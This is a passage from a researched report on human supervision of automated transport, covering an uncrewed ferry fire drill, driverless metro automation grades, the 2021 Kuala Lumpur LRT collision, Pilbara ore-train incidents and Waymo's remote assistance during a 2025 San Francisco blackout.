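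The exercise did not test those 15 minutes of fire, because the firefighters were already alongside for the dummy when the fire started and the passengers had a boat to step into. The passengers were also researchers who had been briefed, and the day was warm with light winds. A real ferry might carry 24 people, including small children, a wheelchair user and someone who speaks neither Swedish nor English, and one of them might panic. The last part of the exercise was also easier than a complete loss of the link, because the operator could still drop the anchor after losing control of everything else. In a complete loss, that command would have failed too.

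Going ashore is usually better than evacuating onto the water. The operator said that in city traffic, even during a fire, the quay is always closer and going there is faster and safer, and he regarded a life raft as a last resort. At three knots, milliAmpere 2 could cross its channel in little over a minute. But a battery fire may stop the thrusters, and the ferry could be stuck a few dozen metres from the quay with smoke on deck.

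The crew are hard to replace in those minutes because they know the vessel and how many people are aboard. On an uncrewed ferry with no passenger list, divers may be unsure whether anyone is still missing, though automatic counting could help. The firefighters said that they normally rely on the crew's knowledge of the vessel, and that some of them might not feel comfortable operating an unfamiliar computer screen, even with instructions. They asked for a small set of emergency buttons that would be the same on every autonomous ferry. They also asked for handles, fenders and more places to board, since they had to jump onto a ledge to open the emergency gate.

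Pulling someone out of the water is probably the hardest task to do without a crew. Estelle carries a rescue sling and a boom for this, but a person has to operate them. Bram and colleagues had earlier run man-overboard drills with three mariners, and one drill used a similar simulated control centre. After the later exercise with the firefighters, the operator suggested a ladder that could extend automatically, but a person weakened by cold water may be unable to climb one. A supervisor ashore can do little more than keep the ferry close and ask passengers to throw a lifebuoy.

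The participants assumed that the operator remains the ferry's captain after firefighters board it, and that the firefighters become responsible for each passenger who steps onto their boat. They did not settle where rescuing people ends and salvaging the vessel begins. Rescue services may need to send more people to an uncrewed ferry to do the work its crew would have done, in which case the city would pay for part of what the ferry company saves on wages.

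The operator found the control room calmer than the bridge during a safety drill, and felt this helped him think clearly. He also warned that an emergency on a screen can feel like a video game, so an operator may respond with too little urgency. At the busiest moments he had to follow the ferry, the radio, the rescue services and the passengers at once, which he described as "too many external links".

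That workload came from one ferry, and an operator ashore would have to watch several to save the company money. The operator in the exercise suggested that a shared safety centre could answer general questions from passengers on many ferries. This would leave him free to deal with the emergency, but nobody would be aboard to help a passenger who could not follow instructions.

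## Driverless metros and the 2021 Kuala Lumpur collision

Unlike airliners and passenger ferries, driverless metros already carry passengers every day with no crew aboard. Engineers made this possible mostly by removing the hazards a driver would have to watch for. Supervisors' work is hardest when a train breaks down in a tunnel and someone has to go and retrieve it.

### From GoA0 to GoA4

Railways classify automation by *grades of automation* (GoA). Hunter and McDermid (2022) explain in *Investigating Human Error Within GoA-2 Metro Lines* that at GoA1 the driver drives the train, but equipment takes over to prevent speeding.

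| Grade | Who drives | Who is aboard |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | The driver, with no automatic safeguard | A driver |
| GoA1 | The driver, with equipment that brakes a train going too fast | A driver |
| GoA2 | The automation between stations, while the driver watches the track and starts the train | A driver |
| GoA3 | The automation | An attendant, who may be anywhere on the train |
| GoA4 | The automation | Nobody, apart from passengers |

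People call both GoA3 and GoA4 trains "driverless", but a GoA3 train has an attendant on board who can walk to a jammed door or lead passengers out of a tunnel. On a GoA4 train, the controller can only talk to the passengers until someone arrives.

A GoA4 metro runs on its own track, in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, so it never meets a car or a cyclist. Sensors on the train communicate with trackside devices as it passes, according to Alstom's *Who drives the driverless train?*. The control centre follows the timetable and requests a route for each train from the *interlocking*, a system that prevents conflicting routes from being set. *Automatic train protection* then limits how far and how fast the train may go, and the train brakes if it loses contact.

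Platform doors keep people off the track at stations. An older survey by UITP, the international association of public transport, found these doors at 85 per cent of stations on automated lines, according to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*. Some stations instead have sensors that stop trains when somebody falls or climbs onto the track. Staff also move around the line, helping passengers and ready to reach a train if it breaks down.

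### How much track, and how safe

UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counted 2,279 kilometres of GoA4 metro in 60 cities at the end of 2023, or 11 per cent of the world's metro length. In 2000 there were 205 kilometres in 13 cities. The 2023 total already exceeded UITP's earlier forecast for 2025, and it has grown since. Gulf News' *List* puts Riyadh's new driverless network alone at 176 kilometres.

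The safety record is much less well documented. Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros* refers to a "proven safety record", a common claim in the industry. Testing this claim would require comparing accidents per passenger-kilometre on lines with and without drivers. UITP publishes no accident figures in its brief, and its data on distance travelled cover too few networks to compare even regions.

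The world's metros carried 58 billion passengers in 2023, and driverless lines had 9 per cent of the cars. If those lines carried the same share of passengers, they provided about five billion journeys. Even if one collision a year on these lines injured 213 people, the highest count from Kuala Lumpur, the risk of being hurt in it would be only roughly one in 25 million per journey.

This doesn't show that driverless lines are safer than others, since many metros with drivers are also very safe. Driverless lines also tend to be newer and have platform doors, which prevent deaths whether or not a driver is aboard.

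Reliability is just as hard to compare. Singapore has one of the largest driverless networks, and a run of disruptions between July and September 2025 affected several of its metro and light rail lines. The disruptions had unrelated causes in signalling, power and trains, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Rail Reliability Taskforce Submits Its Recommendations* (2025). A failure rate can't be calculated from a list of disruptions without the number of journeys, and the list doesn't show what difference a driver would have made.

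### When a driverless train stalls

Procedures differ between metros, but recovering a stalled train usually follows the same order.

| Step | What the control centre can do | What needs a person on site |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | See that the train has stopped or gone silent, and hold the trains behind it | Nothing yet |
| Diagnosis | Read fault messages, look through the cameras and speak to passengers | Finding damage that no sensor or camera covers |
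| Reset | Restart equipment that still communicates | Restarting a computer that has lost contact |
| Moving the train | Send it on automatically if the restart works | Driving it by hand or coupling it to another train |
| Evacuation | Stop other trains, have the power cut and give instructions | Helping people who cannot walk, and checking that the track is clear afterwards |

When a train stops between stations, the controller must first decide how long to keep trying to reset it remotely before sending staff. A reset may take a minute, whereas a member of staff may need much longer to reach the train. If the controller waits too long and the reset fails, passengers are left standing in the stopped train for longer. If some of them open the doors and walk along the track, no train nearby can move until staff have found them.

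Delays also put everyone under pressure to restart the service. After the Singapore disruptions, the taskforce recommended more back-up and bypass systems so that trains could keep running or restart sooner after a minor fault, provided that passengers were safe first. That condition matters because a bypass may suspend one of the protections that let the trains run without drivers, and people then have to provide that protection themselves.

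### The collision on the Kelana Jaya line

On the evening of 24 May 2021, an automatic train carrying 213 passengers collided in a tunnel in Kuala Lumpur with an empty train that a staff member was driving manually. A nine-member government committee completed its investigation within its 14-day deadline, according to Siakap Keli's *Laporan kemalangan LRT dibentang ke Kabinet esok* ("LRT accident report goes to Cabinet tomorrow"). The Sun (2021) reported that most of the committee's evidence came from camera recordings, interviews and technical discussions with suppliers. Mohsen's *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (2021) gives the fullest account of the findings that the transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, presented on 10 June.

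Each train on the line had two on-board computers, one as a back-up for the other. At 6:26 p.m. one of the two on Train 40 failed. The train let its passengers off and set out for the depot, still driving itself on the second computer. At 8:13 p.m. the second computer failed. The train lost contact with the control centre and stopped, as its designers had intended, between KLCC station and Kampung Baru, the next station south.

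The controllers could no longer move Train 40 from their desks. They ordered a *hostler*, the line's name for someone who drives a train by hand, to reset both computers and take the train south to Dang Wangi, the station after Kampung Baru, where it could run automatically again. Train 81, with the passengers, was waiting behind Train 40 on the same track at KLCC. To keep Train 81 there, the controllers had applied a *manual route reservation*, which closes a stretch of line to automatic trains while someone drives there by hand.

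The hostler drove north instead, back towards KLCC. Numbers in the tunnel mark each section of track, and Wee said poor conditions may have kept the hostler from identifying them. The hostler did not report the numbers to the control centre, and the controllers did not ask for them, so they knew where Train 40 had stopped but not which way it was now travelling.

They then lifted the reservation without confirming that Train 40 was back under automatic control, Selangor Journal reported. Train 81 left KLCC and collided head-on with Train 40. The crash happened at 8:33 p.m., according to Siakap Keli, 20 minutes after Train 40 had stopped.

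Nobody died, but counts of the injured vary widely. Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, reported 47 serious and 166 minor injuries, which together account for every passenger on Train 81. Mohsen reports that 64 people went to hospital, six of them to intensive care. The two counts probably use different definitions of a serious injury, and the larger one may include people who needed no treatment.

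### Who was to blame

The day after the crash, Wee said a preliminary investigation had found the hostler negligent, according to The Star's *LRT train mishap* (2021). The committee later found that the controllers had also ignored critical procedures.

Norlia Noah, chief executive of the line's owner, Prasarana, said that the hostler and the control centre followed procedures at first, then dropped them under pressure from poor radio reception and service delays (Free Malaysia Today, *Poor signal, delays pushed LRT driver to ignore SOPs*, 2021). Prasarana had an interest in how the public saw the accident, but her account explains the sequence better than carelessness does. Poor reception would have made it hard for a controller to get the track numbers, and the trains queuing behind Train 81 would have given the controller a strong reason to stop trying.

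In April 2026 the Land Public Transport Agency upheld a 100,000-ringgit fine against the operator, Rapid Rail, and blamed poor maintenance. Malay Mail's *Land Public Transport Agency upholds RM100,000 fine against Rapid Rail* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the "limb rail" had been "unreadable in both directions". This seems to contradict the committee, which had said that Prasarana's maintenance was in order.

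"Limb rail" is probably a mistake for LIM rail. The line's trains have linear induction motors (LIMs), which push against a metal rail laid between the running rails. If the section numbers were on that rail and had become illegible, the two findings are consistent, because the committee's head, Isham Ishak, had said that the trains were well kept, and the agency was complaining about the track. In that case, the hostler would have been driving in a tunnel without readable signs.

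The courts may examine these accounts further. Eight passengers sued Prasarana and Rapid Rail, which denied negligence and suggested that the passengers had wholly or partly caused their own injuries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Prasarana, Rapid deny negligence in May 2021 LRT crash* (2023). Another passenger's case is set for trial in January 2028.

### Two people in the cab

The committee made 23 recommendations. Five were due within three months, 11 within six and the other seven later, as Selangor Journal's *LRT train collision* (2021) sets out. By May 2022 the companies had carried out the first 16, according to The Star's *All short and medium-term LRT improvements already implemented, says Transport Ministry* (2022).

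Prasarana first changed its rules for manual driving. It put two hostlers on every hand-driven train in the tunnels, and Bernama's *Improvement of LRT operations* (2021) adds that one of them acts as safety and compliance officer. The hostler and the control centre must now confirm which way the train is facing before it moves. A buffer zone keeps automatic trains further from a faulty one, and hand-driven trains may not exceed 20 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a train that brakes at one metre per second per second stops in about 15 metres, so the driver has a fair chance of stopping in time for anything visible in the headlights.

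The second hostler provides the cross-checking that a lone pilot or drone operator lacks. But two people in a dark tunnel can make the same mistake about which way is south. These measures also leave the controllers dependent on what they hear over the radio. Track sensors such as axle counters, which count the wheels entering and leaving each section, could have shown Train 40 moving north even with both its computers dead. A system using such sensors could also have blocked Train 81's release.

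### Automation, manual driving or the mixture

The automation failed first, when Train 40 lost both computers. Wee called the double failure a coincidence. Nobody has said why the train was still on its way to the depot an hour and 47 minutes after the first fault, which gave the second more time to occur. The failure stopped an empty train in a tunnel and hurt no one. The automation on Train 81 appears to have worked as designed, since the train moved when the controllers allowed it to move, along a line that seemed clear.

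Driving by hand was more dangerous because the hostler went the wrong way. But if the reservation had stayed in force, his would have been the only train moving on a closed stretch of track. Train 81 would have been stationary at KLCC, where he might have stopped in time or someone on the platform might have stopped him. At worst, he would have hit it at low speed.

The mistake led to a head-on collision because of the decision to let an automatic train into a tunnel where a person was still driving another train. Automatic protection normally keeps trains apart using the position each one transmits. Train 40 could not transmit its position, so for those 20 minutes the only protection was the reservation, which a controller could lift by mistake. Mixing automatic and manual driving was therefore the main danger, although better radio, readable numbers or one more question from the control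 centre would each probably have prevented the crash.

A similar collision happened in Helsinki without any automation. At 2 a.m. on 27 July 2016, a metro train on a test run left Itäkeskus station and struck the side of a parked training train. According to the official summary, *Collision of metro trains in Itäkeskus, Helsinki, on 27 July 2016* (2023), the controller had given the driver an exceptional signal without telling him why. The test train derailed, nobody was hurt, and the accident cost about 626,000 euros. In both cities, a driver operating a train manually and a controller had different understandings of the same stretch of track. An extra driver on Train 81 might have seen the headlights and braked, although having a driver in the cab did not prevent the Helsinki collision.

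The Kuala Lumpur controllers had far more time than the crew of Air France 447. They could have held Train 81 at the platform for another half hour, and this would only have made the delay longer. The accident happened because they did not wait, which an incident manager on a metro can nearly always do.

### Seven seconds in Yokohama

In an accident in Japan, the control centre had no such choice. On 1 June 2019, an unstaffed train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama set off the wrong way from Shin-Sugita, the end of the line, and hit the buffers about 25 metres behind it, injuring more than a dozen passengers. A wire that should have carried the change of direction to the motors had broken, so the motors kept the direction they had used on arrival.

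The train was doing roughly 25 kilometres an hour when it hit the buffers. If it accelerated steadily, the run took about seven seconds. A controller would have had to notice the movement among all the other trains on the screen, realise it was going the wrong way and send a stop command, and the train would still have needed time to brake. A driver in the cab would have immediately felt the train move the wrong way, and might have braked in time to soften the impact.

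No staffing level in the control centre would have prevented the Yokohama accident. The only reliable defence was a design feature such as a circuit that cuts power to the motors unless it receives a valid direction. Yokohama is therefore much better evidence against the automation than Kuala Lumpur is. The two accidents also suggest different conclusions about the value of having people on trains. The Yokohama operator put drivers back on its trains for about three months while it fixed the fault, but in Kuala Lumpur the train with a person in the cab was the one going the wrong way.

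### What the driver was doing

When Helsinki was planning to run its metro without drivers from 2014, Finnish researchers studied what the drivers did. They published three connected studies in *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011). An earlier paper on the same drivers, *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work*, drew on interviews, field observations and a workshop.

Starting and stopping the train and opening the doors turned out to be a small part of a driver's job. Drivers also anticipated, observed and interpreted what was happening around the train, and reacted to it. A driver might see an unsteady passenger on the next platform and come in slowly, or hear a new noise from a wheel and report it before the wheel fails. Drivers were also an important link between other metro workers, such as controllers, station staff and mechanics. The researchers concluded that automation could worsen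 service and create safety problems if nobody accounted for these roles.

Some of a driver's roles are easy to replace. Platform doors protect unsteady passengers better than a watchful driver can, and a vibration sensor may detect a bad wheel before a driver would hear it. The driver's role as a link between people is harder to replace, because nobody thinks of it as a task until it fails. On the Kelana Jaya line, that role suddenly fell to a hostler who had not been on the train and had to tell the controllers, over a poor radio, where he was and what he could see. A regular driver would have been in touch with them all evening and would have known which way the train had been travelling when it stopped.

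The study describes what drivers contributed but doesn't count how many accidents or delays they prevented. Metros in dozens of other cities have run without drivers, so the hidden work is not indispensable everywhere. Helsinki, however, never completed its plan. Its transport company, Kaupunkiliikenne, says in *Become a driver* that it employs more than 600 metro and tram drivers and expects to need more.

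In *Challenges of replacing train drivers in driverless and unattended railway mainline systems*, Jansson, Olsson and Fröidh (2023) used the written descriptions in delay logs to study a similar question on ordinary Swedish railways. They object that people often discuss driverless trains and trains with no staff as if they posed the same problems. The problems differ when a train stalls, because an attendant is already on board a staffed driverless train, while a hostler has to travel to an unstaffed one.

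### Why main lines are harder

Most railways lack the closed track that makes a GoA4 metro possible. Trains share the track with freight, maintenance machines and older trains with different equipment, and the track crosses roads. Stene (2018) explains that fatal collisions between trains happen most often because drivers pass signals at danger, which automatic protection can largely prevent. But most accidents at level crossings come from mistakes or violations by road users, which automating the train does not correct. Most minor crossings in Europe have only a fixed sign, which doesn't show whether a train is approaching. Animals on the track cause many less serious incidents.

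A train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour and slowing by 0.7 metres per second per second needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop, so a camera has to see a long way ahead to help. Human drivers often cannot see that far either, and many collisions with cars or elk are unavoidable whoever is driving. The driver contributes more after a collision, when someone has to protect the track, look for injured people and check whether the train can move. Help can come from the next station on a metro, but it may be an hour away on a line through a forest. Unstaffed main-line trains so far mostly carry ore through places where few people live.

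European railways are therefore starting with lower grades of automation. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) examined the step from GoA1 to GoA2, where a driver stays in the cab. A desk study of Swedish railways found that drivers would move towards supervising, with more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. In a Dutch simulation with people in several roles, traffic controllers and network controllers had more work because the information from the automatic trains did not match their existing systems and procedures.

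The project also surveyed 519 European passengers and found strong acceptance of GoA2 and GoA3, both of which keep a staff member on the train.

Remote driving could back up trains whose automation fails. With a good enough link, a driver in an office could have replaced the hostler and might have moved the train within minutes. In Sweden, researchers had 15 licensed drivers operate a prototype train both from the cab and by remote control, then try two remote workstation designs based on their comments. Such a study can help identify what drivers need to see and feel, but 15 drivers are far too few to measure safety. Remote driving would also have done little for Train 40 unless its cameras and data link had worked independently of the two computers that failed.

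Japanese main-line projects have concentrated on automating the driving while keeping someone aboard for emergencies. JR Kyushu runs automatic passenger trains on the Kashii Line near Fukuoka with an attendant in the front cab who can stop the train but does not need a full driver's licence. JR East announced in 2024 that its first bullet trains without staff would run only between Niigata station and the depot, with no passengers aboard. It plans to run passenger trains on the same high-speed line, which has no level crossings, with an attendant but no driver in the mid-2030s.

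## Ore trains supervised from Perth

The best-known main-line trains that run with nobody aboard carry iron ore across the Pilbara, a thinly populated region in the north of Western Australia. The mining company Rio Tinto owns the trains and calls the system AutoHaul. Like a GoA4 metro, AutoHaul needs no staff on the train, but its trains run in the open and cross public roads.

### What the controllers do

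A loaded AutoHaul train can have three locomotives and 240 ore cars, and is roughly 2.4 kilometres long. Each car holds an estimated 118 tonnes of ore, according to *Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed*, so a full train carries about 28,000 tonnes. Rio Tinto's controllers work in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres to the south.

Onboard computers control the power and brakes within the limits the signalling allows. The controllers watch where the trains are, decide which goes first, hold trains back when there is trouble ahead and send people to failed trains. In the terms used earlier, this is remote supervision with occasional remote assistance.

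Rio Tinto says it has cameras on the locomotives and at every public level crossing. The cameras can help only with some dangers, because the trains take so long to stop. In 2018 a heavier train owned by BHP, a rival with its own railway in the Pilbara, made an emergency stop from 60 kilometres an hour in about a kilometre. From 80 kilometres an hour, the same brakes would take nearly 1.8 times the distance to stop it, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A controller who sees a lorry stuck on a crossing might therefore prevent a collision if the train is still more than a minute away, but nobody could stop the train in time to avoid a car that drives out in front of it.

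When a train breaks down, people have to travel to it. After one train separated in May 2024, Rio Tinto sent drivers from two depots, while another driver brought three relief locomotives from the port at Cape Lambert. The crew was still coupling up four hours later.

### Dates, results and jobs

Rio Tinto approved AutoHaul in 2012 and planned to finish it in 2015, but did not run its first fully driverless test until October 2017. The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) approved unstaffed running in May 2018. The first loaded train without a driver reached Cape Lambert that July after a journey of about 280 kilometres. By the end of the year, the company described the system as fully in operation.

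An Australian railway needs ONRSR's accreditation. Before accrediting a new section of Sydney's driverless metro, ONRSR checked whether the operator had identified all the risks and had suitable systems to manage them, according to its *Annual Report 2024–2025*. Under this approach, the operator has to work out how many controllers and recovery crews it needs and justify its choice.

Most of the published results come from Rio Tinto. It said at the end of 2018 that its trains had travelled more than a million kilometres without drivers since July. It also claimed a safety benefit, because it would no longer have to drive crews about 1.5 million kilometres a year to and from their trains. This is plausible on remote roads, though the company still has to drive staff to breakdowns.

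The trains have also derailed several times. Mining Monthly's *Australian Transport Safety Bureau*, an index of the magazine's reports, lists the derailment of 20 wagons of an autonomous train in September 2022 and another Rio Tinto derailment in June 2023. Shaw (2024) reported in *Rio Tinto’s autonomous train derails in Western Australia* that a derailment 120 kilometres from the port of Dampier in February 2024 involved 38 wagons. Rio Tinto said AutoHaul's systems had "worked as required", according to QMEB's *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry*. This may well be true, because a broken rail or wheel can derail a train with or without a driver.

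The list doesn't include the distance travelled or the causes, so it cannot show whether AutoHaul is safer than human drivers, who also have accidents. *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024), from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how a BHP driver who had been sleeping badly ran into the back of another ore train at low speed at Port Hedland in March 2024.

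Some of Rio Tinto's drivers now wait at depots until a train fails, then go out to it, couple it to relief locomotives and drive it in. The Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024) calls them network locomotive drivers. The union does not say how many driving jobs have gone. It says its members have accepted automation but are deeply concerned about whether drivers can still meet the competency standards the job requires. This is the problem Bainbridge described, in which people who seldom drive take over after something has gone wrong.

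### A runaway with a driver outside

The most dramatic intervention from Perth was in BHP's runaway of 5 November 2018, which involved a train with a driver. *Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed* wrongly counts it as an earlier failure of an autonomous train. ATSB's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022) gives a detailed account.

The train weighed about 42,500 tonnes and was 2,860 metres long, with 268 ore cars, two locomotives at the front and two in the middle. Its driver was on a sixth consecutive night shift.

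| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:38 a.m. | An electrical connector between two cars comes apart, and the train brakes automatically |
| 3:40 | The train stops on a downhill slope, 210.7 kilometres from Port Hedland |
| 3:53 | The driver leaves the cab to apply the handbrakes, car by car |
| 4:22 | A maintenance gang arrives to help, but goes to the wrong train |
| 4:38 | The brakes release on most of the cars, and the train rolls away |
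| 4:44 | The driver of a stationary train reports the runaway passing at about 50 kilometres an hour |
| 4:46 | The runaway's own driver declares an emergency by radio |
| 5:02 | The controllers learn that the gang has been working on the wrong train |
| 5:09 | The runaway passes over a level crossing at about 128 kilometres an hour |
| 5:20 | The controllers set the points at Turner to derail it |
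| 5:26 | The train reaches the points at 144 kilometres an hour |

A conventional train brake depends on a compressed-air pipe running the length of the train. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve on each car applies the brakes. BHP had added an electronic system that sends braking commands to every car at once through a cable and keeps the air pipe full. When the cable parted, a battery-powered device on each car held the brakes on. The devices were designed to shut down after 60 minutes, and when they did, the brakes released.

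The driver could have prevented this by moving the brake handle to its emergency position before leaving the cab. That would have emptied the air pipe, and the older system would have held the train without electricity. The instructions required this step, but BHP had not clearly explained why it mattered, and drivers had to remember it unaided. The ATSB thought the driver's fatigue was probably high enough to affect performance, but did not conclude that it had contributed to the runaway.

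The train was safe for only about an hour after it stopped, though stopped trains are usually safe. The driver expected the brakes to hold, and the controller spent that hour arranging help and calling every ten minutes for updates.

As another sensible precaution, the controller had set the signals on the neighbouring track to red, which stopped an empty ore train nearby. In the dark, the gang sent to help mistook it for the train in trouble and began to apply its handbrakes. Even at the right train, the gang would have had only 16 minutes before the brakes released, so the mistake may not have changed the outcome. But because of it, the controllers believed until 4:44, when they heard of the runaway, that people were securing the rear of the loaded train.

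### The decision to derail it

The driver had slipped when the train moved and knocked the radio off its channel, which delayed the emergency call. By then the controllers had heard about the runaway from the driver of the empty train. They set a signal ahead of the runaway to red. Its automatic protection sent a brake request, as it had when the train first rolled, but the request went to the electronic system that had shut down. The train passed the signal at about 80 kilometres an hour.

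The controllers could still get people out of the way. They told the drivers of three other trains on the line ahead to stop, climb down and move to a safe place. The runaway reached 162 kilometres an hour, when the limit for a loaded train was 60, and later passed one of those trains, which was on the next track. It also crossed a road at more than twice its permitted speed. If the warning lights there came on when a train reached a fixed point, motorists had less than half the usual warning time.

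Letting the train run was a poor option. The climb towards Woodstock slowed it, but the line then fell again towards Port Hedland and the train gained speed. At a steady 144 kilometres an hour, it would have reached the port about 50 minutes after passing Turner. A set of points at Turner could switch it to the other track, but it was going too fast to take them safely.

The lead locomotives got through and ran on for 1.6 kilometres with one derailed car still attached. Behind them, the derailment destroyed 245 cars, the two middle locomotives and about two kilometres of track. Nobody was hurt. The train had run 91 kilometres in 48 minutes. BHP closed part of its railway for five days and lost about four million tons of output, BusinessLIVE (2019) reported.

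Distance made little difference to the decision. BHP's centre was about 1,500 kilometres from the railway, according to The New Daily's *Handbrakes applied to wrong BHP iron ore train before Pilbara runaway derailment* (2019), but staff had 34 minutes between the driver's emergency call and setting the points, so a signal delay of even several seconds would not have mattered. All the commands meant to work the train's brakes had failed, but the points still worked because they were part of the track.

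It also helped that the train carried only ore, that its driver was far behind it, and that BHP owned everything likely to be destroyed. The controllers could choose where the train would crash and make sure that nearby train crews had moved away. But BHP's emergency procedures did not ensure that its controllers would warn the neighbouring railways.

The controllers had an easier chance to help at 3:50, when the driver was still in the cab and talking to them. One question about the brake handle could have prevented the runaway. BHP now requires the driver to fill in a form about the emergency braking and confirm the steps with train control before climbing down. This means somebody in Perth checks the work of a driver who is alone and perhaps tired, which is probably a better use of a remote supervisor than derailing a runaway train. BHP also requires a supervisor to pass messages between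 the driver and any gang sent to help.

### The collision of 13 May 2024

Mining Monthly reported in July 2024 that the ATSB had left follow-up of the AutoHaul collision to ONRSR. ONRSR's annual report for the year to June 2025 describes three investigations that led to charges, none of them about this accident. The fullest account comes from the Mining and Energy Union, which had members at the scene but was also in dispute with Rio Tinto.

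According to the union, a loaded AutoHaul train broke apart behind its eighteenth car at 8:05 p.m. on 12 May, after applying too much power over a crest. The union says this happens regularly there. Drivers took the front portion away, leaving 222 loaded cars on the track. Shortly after midnight, a crew at the northern end was starting to couple them to the relief locomotives.

At about 12:10 a.m. a Mayday call on the train controllers' radio channel warned of a potential collision. The crew thought the call might concern the relief locomotives, but another loaded AutoHaul train was coming from the south. At about 12:23 it ran into the rear of the stationary cars.

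Early reports differed on which train had caused the crash. Reuters' *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia* (2024) gave the regulator's first version, in which the recovery train hit the train it had come to help. Rio Tinto said an autonomous train had hit stationary wagons. The company's account fits the union's version better than the regulator's, because the relief locomotives had drivers.

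The two sides also disagreed about the danger to staff. Rio Tinto said nobody was nearby, but the union said six workers were aboard the disabled train or within metres of it. Both accounts may be true, since the 222 cars stretched more than two kilometres and the workers were at the far end from the impact. The union's objection is still reasonable, because the workers could have been anywhere along the train while searching for damage.

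### A permission sent to the wrong train

The union blames a procedure called the "On-Site" override, which Rio Tinto had recently introduced after another collision on its network, at Marandoo. The override lets a relief locomotive approach a disabled train. It relies on a driver aboard the locomotive to speak to the person in charge on the ground and stop short of the protected area. The union believes the controllers mistakenly sent the override to the loaded train in the south.

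If so, the controller presumably believed the permission was going to the relief locomotives. According to the union, a supervisor had to check and approve the permission, and must have missed the mistake too. Two people reading the same train number on the same screen may easily misread it in the same way. The people on site could not correct them because they had no reason to expect a train from behind.

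A driver aboard might have noticed. The union says a driver would have had 30 seconds to respond to the override before the train braked automatically. It does not explain why the driverless train did not also brake after 30 seconds. Perhaps the timer ran only when a driver had taken charge. The union understands that the override should never have been sent to an AutoHaul train, and software that blocked it would have been a much stronger safeguard than the supervisor's approval.

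Rio Tinto rejected the union's claims but has published little explanation. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reports that the company suspended the override during its investigation, but said it was confident that its signalling, AutoHaul and its procedures were safe. The union took the suspension as tacit confirmation of its claims, but the suspension proves little, because a careful operator might suspend a suspect procedure before knowing whether it was to blame. MacNamara's *Autonomous train derailment under investigation* (2024) reports that ONRSR's enquiries did concentrate on the signalling and on whether staff had followed it.

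The most puzzling part is the 13 minutes between the Mayday and the crash. At 60 kilometres an hour a train covers 13 kilometres in that time, many times the distance it needs to stop. If the union's times are right, someone knew of the danger early enough to stop the train, and either the controllers had no command that would do so or they did not use it effectively. The crew was unsure which train was the threat, and the controllers may have been too. Neither Rio Tinto nor ONRSR has published an explanation, which is needed to judge whether remote supervision of trains works.

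In 2018 the controllers knew which train was running away, and they had a command that worked whatever state the train was in. In 2024 the remote intervention seems to have created the danger by removing a protection that would have kept the second train back. The radio warning did not save the train, though it could have saved lives if the crew had been at the other end. As in the Kuala Lumpur collision, the accident happened while people were recovering a failed train and automatic trains were still running nearby.

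### If there had been passengers

The Pilbara railways show that people can routinely direct heavy trains over public level crossings from 1,500 kilometres away. They provide much less evidence about how safe it would be to direct passenger trains this way. A derailment in which a mining company loses 38 wagons could kill hundreds of people if the train were full of passengers. ONRSR's *Rail Safety Report 2023–2024* counts five collisions on Australian running lines that year, none involving a passenger train, and says that whether a passenger train is involved is a major determinant of the risk.

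Controllers could hardly derail a runaway train on purpose if people were aboard. They would have to find a long climb or an empty track where it could slow down, or hope that somebody on the train could reach a brake. A passenger railway would therefore need brakes that the control centre, or the train itself, could apply after any single failure. BHP's train had three connected systems for this, but one missed step on the brake handle left none of them working.

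Recovery would also have to be much faster, because ore can wait four hours for a relief locomotive, but passengers in a stopped train may run short of water or become ill. Carrying passengers adds hazards that ore trains don't have, even when the driving works perfectly. In April 2025 a driverless metro train in Sydney left Chatswood station with a side door open and reached 99 kilometres an hour before it stopped in a tunnel, according to ONRSR's annual report.

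Rio Tinto and BHP each run their own trains on their own track, so each can change a rule for everyone on its network at once. On a shared railway, a controller may have to deal with several companies. ATSB's *Ore train collision near Cloncurry final report* (2026) describes a line in Queensland where a freight train struck the rear wagons of another that had stopped more than 300 metres short of its marker. The controller had limited means of checking that the track was clear. Such a line would need new trackside equipment before it could carry driverless passenger trains, because a supervisor cannot protect a train from an obstruction that the control centre cannot detect.

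## Robotaxis and the 2025 San Francisco blackout

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are probably the largest current test of people answering requests for help from automated passenger vehicles. Driverless metros carry far more passengers, but their controllers deal mainly with timetables and breakdowns. A robotaxi shares the street with cyclists, roadworks and double-parked vans, and its software often sends a person a request for advice. The leading American operator is Alphabet's Waymo. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, giving more than 400,000 rides a week.

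When a power cut hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo had hundreds of cars in the affected streets. Stopped cars became the problem, even though being able to stop almost anywhere ought to make a car much easier to supervise remotely than an airliner.

### From the car's question to its next move

Waymo programs its cars to treat a junction with failed traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software may first send a confirmation request to a remote agent. The car waits while the agent looks at the video from its cameras and answers. This is remote assistance in the sense used earlier, since the software can use or reject the advice and the car does its own driving.

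Agents do not watch the cars between requests, so they start each call without knowing the car's recent history. The specialists in NASA's experiments started the same way, but a robotaxi agent is usually helping a car that is standing still. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, estimates in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that a person called in while things are going badly wrong may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand the situation. A remote person, who lacks a driver's physical cues, may find it harder still. Koopman thinks people who help occasionally may be reliable only after the car has made itself stable.

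Waymo's agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty at any time, half of them in the United States. The US agents include an Event Response Team, which handles crashes, talks to the emergency services and is the only team that can move a stopped car.

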